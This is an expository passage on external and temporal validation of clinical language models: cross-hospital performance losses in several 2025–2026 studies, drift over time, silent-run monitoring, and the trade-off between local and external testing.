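Davis, Sounack and colleagues (2026), in *MedSlice*, kept the labelling even more constant. Their models were trained to find two parts of a cancer doctor's note, the patient's recent history and the assessment and plan. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (eight billion weights) on 487 breast cancer notes. On 660 notes from their institution's other two cancer groups, gastrointestinal and neurological, the model's F1 was 0.89 for the history and 0.94 for the plan. The nurse practitioner who had labelled many of these notes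 then used the same codebook to label 50 breast cancer notes from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), on which the model scored 0.82 and 0.87.

A loss of 7 points is modest for this task, since headings and layout vary between hospitals and a model that finds sections could come to depend on them. GPT-4o, prompted but not fine-tuned, had scored 0.78 and 0.79 on the 660 notes. The paper doesn't report GPT-4o's score on the UCSF notes, so we can't tell whether the trained model would have kept its lead there. Davis and colleagues describe their method as "institution-agnostic", which is a strong claim to base on 50 notes from one outside hospital. Both institutions are academic centres, and community hospitals may write notes quite differently.

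### Comparing the loss with that of an untrained model

If the outside notes are simply harder, a model that never trained on either hospital's notes should also lose points. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals*, made this comparison with messages patients sent to the online service of a hospital in Guangdong, China. The models sorted messages into eight categories, such as renewing a prescription or asking about a test result. The researchers fine-tuned MacBERT, a Chinese encoder with 0.1 billion weights, using a set of 4,814 labelled messages. They prompted two models with seven billion weights, Qwen2.5 and the medical model HuatuoGPT-II, without giving them examples. The outside test used 497 messages from Haodf, a national consultation website, labelled with the same categories. The table gives weighted F1, which averages the categories in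 proportion to their size.

| Model | Use | Home hospital | National website | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacBERT | Fine-tuned | 0.680 | 0.582 | 9.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | Prompted | 0.585 | 0.389 | 19.6 |
| HuatuoGPT-II | Prompted | 0.595 | 0.390 | 20.5 |

(The abstract gives 0.578 for MacBERT and 0.190 for HuatuoGPT-II on the website's messages. The figures in the table agree with the paper's detailed results.)

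The prompted models had learned nothing from the Guangdong hospital, so overfitting to its messages can't explain their drop of about 20 points. The website's messages must have been harder to sort, or must have fitted the eight categories less well. The researchers had derived those categories from a cluster analysis of the hospital's messages. MacBERT's loss of 9.8 points is therefore weak evidence that it had overfitted. Its training seems to have taught it what the categories mean, and much of that carried over to the website's messages.

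This is good evidence that a fine-tuned model can hold up better than a prompted one, but the prompted models were small and might have done better with a description and examples of each category. About 9 percent of the labelled messages from the home hospital contained more than one request, and annotators labelled these by the request that would decide where to send the patient. Local rules of this kind favour a fine-tuned model.

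The same comparison gives the opposite result for Pakistan. Hasheminasab and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning, and its F1 was 0.77 on the American notes and 0.91 on the Pakistani ones. The Pakistani notes were therefore probably not harder in general, and the American-trained models did worse on them because of something specific to what they had learned. GPT-3.5's 0.91 is also higher than the 0.83 of the best locally trained model, but the two figures may not be comparable. GPT-3.5's recall and accuracy are identical in every test, as they would be if the researchers had weighted each category by its size when averaging. The other models' recall and accuracy differ widely, so the team probably scored them another way.

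### Gaps that internal tests missed

External tests can also reveal differences between models that score the same at the original site. Qwen2.5 with seven billion weights and Llama 3 with 70 billion both scored 0.81 in Manizales, but they scored 0.65 and 0.77 respectively in Antioquia.

Ma, Achiche and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model-based triage to identify antiretroviral therapy adherence barriers*, found a similar pattern in messages from people with HIV. Their models sorted sentences by the reason a person might miss doses of medication, such as side effects, money or stigma. The 13,780 labelled sentences came mainly from a chatbot for patients and from interviews. The outside test used 1,000 sentences from online forums and a Quebec information service. The table gives macro-averaged F1.

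| Model | Weights | Internal test | Outside test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 110 million | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Flan-T5-base | 248 million | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Flan-T5-large | 760 million | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Flan-T5-xl | 3 billion | 0.83 | 0.71 |

A team with only the internal test would have picked BERT-base, which was the weakest of the four models on outside data. Even BERT-base did slightly better on the outside sentences than GPT-4.1, a much larger model, which scored 0.62 when prompted with five examples. Performance fell more on a second task, grading the risk that a patient would miss doses, where the best model's F1 dropped from 0.80 to 0.57. Annotators agreed less on risk (kappa 0.71) than on reasons (0.83), so less consistent labels may explain part of the larger drop.

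The internal scores may have been too high. The researchers split the sentences at random, and 6,185 of them came from only 27 interviews, so sentences from the same person would have landed in both the training and test sets. This leakage could explain some of the apparent drop in scores on outside data, where it was absent. The researchers also used the outside scores to help choose the best models, which makes those models' outside scores slightly too high.

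Some of the models' errors on the internal test suggest what might go wrong elsewhere. The model classed a sentence about a stigma-related barrier as one about daily habits. The researchers attribute this to the word "travel", which may often have appeared with the habits label because the chatbot's training material includes advice on taking medication while travelling. The model also classed "drug holiday", a planned break from medication, as a habit. These explanations are plausible, but to confirm them the researchers would have to remove or replace the words and see whether the answers changed.

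### Later periods

A hospital's own notes also change as it adopts new drugs, forms and record systems and as staff come and go. Hu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Impression-regularized finetuning enables small language models to extract cervical spine fractures*, tested how well fine-tuned models perform after such changes. They trained models to identify which bones in the neck had a new fracture, using 1,064 neck scan reports that a Toronto hospital produced in 2017, then tested them on 7,503 reports from 2018 to 2022.

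With LoRA, Gemma 3 (four billion weights) had a macro-averaged F1 of 0.885 on the later reports. A variant of the training raised this to 0.909. The model also wrote several short summaries of the fracture findings, and the one that agreed most closely with the labels became an extra training target. Across overlapping 90-day windows, F1 averaged 0.871 (standard deviation 0.062) with ordinary LoRA and 0.893 (standard deviation 0.055) with the variant.

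Some of that variation is chance, because a 90-day window contained only about 53 positive labels on average, spread over eight sites in the neck. A 27-billion-weight Gemma model without fine-tuning varied almost as much between windows (0.053), so the variation seems to come largely from the reports rather than from the fine-tuned model going out of date. The study is reasonably good evidence that a model for a narrow radiology task can stay accurate for five years. It can't show how much accuracy the model lost after 2017, because the researchers used all the 2017 reports for development and had none left for comparison. Reports of broken bones may also change less over time than doctors' notes about side effects.

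*Leveraging sequence-to-sequence models for semantic annotation of Dutch pathology reports* trained its models on reports from 2000 to 2016 and tested them on reports from 2017 to 2023. The paper acknowledges that changes in how pathologists write and annotate may have affected the results.

A prompted model can also change when the company that hosts it replaces or updates it. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews*, fine-tuned Qwen2 (seven billion weights) to work out from phone calls whether heart patients had died, been in hospital or taken medication. Its answers agreed with the reference labels 93.7 percent of the time, compared with 72.5 percent for the same model without fine-tuning. In tests of change over time, it was also more stable than different versions of GPT-4. Any fixed copy of a model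 has this advantage, whether or not it has been fine-tuned. A fixed copy will still make new mistakes if the calls themselves change, which this test didn't examine. The 1,046 interviews came from three hospitals, but the researchers pooled them for cross-validation, so the overall score doesn't show how the model would do at a hospital that contributed no training data.

### Monitoring a model in use

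Before clinicians rely on a system, a hospital can run it silently, so that it processes new notes as they arrive but nobody acts on its answers. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* describes a silent run from May to July 2025. The system looked for side effects of cancer immunotherapy, such as inflammation of the bowel or lungs, in 884 notes. Its F1 for detecting them was 0.76, lower than on the older notes used before. The researchers attribute the drop to changes in documentation and in the mix of patients. The system's severity grades matched those of the human reviewers for 62 percent of notes.

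That system uses language models as agents, so the evidence may not apply to a model fine-tuned on a few hundred notes. Three months is also a short time. No study described here followed a fine-tuned model through years of routine use with regular checks on its accuracy.

The 500-note example shows why such checks take a lot of work. If the hospital installed its model on wards where 12.2 percent of notes record a side effect, and the model's error rates stayed the same, the model would flag about 20 percent of notes, and about half of the flags would be right. A clinician can measure precision with fairly little work by reading 50 flagged notes, which gives a margin of error of 14 points either way.

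Recall is harder to monitor because the missed side effects are scattered among the notes that the model did not flag, about 3 in 100 of which contain one. If a new form lowered recall from 80 to 60 percent, that rate would rise to about 6 in 100. Clinicians would have to read about 280 unflagged notes to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm.

The hospital can also track the share of notes that the model flags, which needs no labelling. In this case the share would fall from about 20 to 17 percent, which would show up over a few thousand notes. The same fall could mean that side effects had become rarer, so the team can use it to decide when to read more notes, but not as a substitute for reading them. Changes in the form are easier to catch. If the developers learn from the record system that the pharmacists' "Medication review" form is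 about to disappear, they can test the model beforehand on notes without the heading.

### One external test or repeated local tests

Journals and regulators often treat a successful test at a second hospital as the mark of a trustworthy model. Some researchers think that regular tests at each hospital that uses the model matter more. *Predicting Clinical Management Decisions from Referral Information*, a study of models that predict decisions in child psychiatry, supports this view by noting that a model's performance depends on the setting and the period. Later patients were referred by a different mix of departments, and some decisions had become more or less common, so the earlier score was for a different situation. The models in the study were not language models, but the argument applies equally to them.

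The cross-hospital results above also support testing models locally. Losses ranged from 2 points for Mixtral in Antioquia to 26 for GatorTron in Pakistan, and a test in one of those places would have been a poor guide to the other. Before installing a model, a hospital needs to know how it performs on the hospital's own notes. For a yes/no task, the hospital can measure this with reasonable precision on a few hundred labelled notes, and it can repeat the test after its forms, drug list or record system change.

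The main objection to local tests is that they can miss a model's dependence on local features. If the heading "Medication review" appears in every year's notes, a model that depends on it will pass every yearly test. An external test could expose this dependence at once, even if nobody had suspected it. *Development and Temporal Validation of Staged Prediction Models*, a study of models that predict lung failure after chest surgery, makes the related point that tests over time at one centre do not show that a model will work elsewhere.

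Local testing can be enough for a hospital that uses the model only on its own wards, as long as the form stays in use and the heading is not the only reason the model finds side effects. The team can check for reliance on the heading by calculating recall separately for local notes without it, but only if someone has thought of the heading. The internal HIV test also shows that local scores can make a weaker model look like the best choice before anyone has installed it.

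Some hospitals also can't test a model locally. A small clinic may not have the 246 side-effect notes needed to measure recall to within 5 points, or clinicians with time to label them. It has to rely on others' tests, and several external tests at different kinds of hospital would help it far more than one.

Once a hospital is running a model it built for its own use, repeated local tests are more useful than an external test, because they measure the errors that its own patients would face. An external test is most useful before then, and it is essential for a model that others will use. It need not take much work. The developers in the 500-note example could send their yes/no model and labelling guidelines to a neighbouring hospital, which would run the model on its own computers and label 100 notes. If its clinicians labelled the notes twice, once by the developers' rules and once by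 their own, comparing the two F1 scores would show how much of any drop in performance came from a different definition of a side effect.
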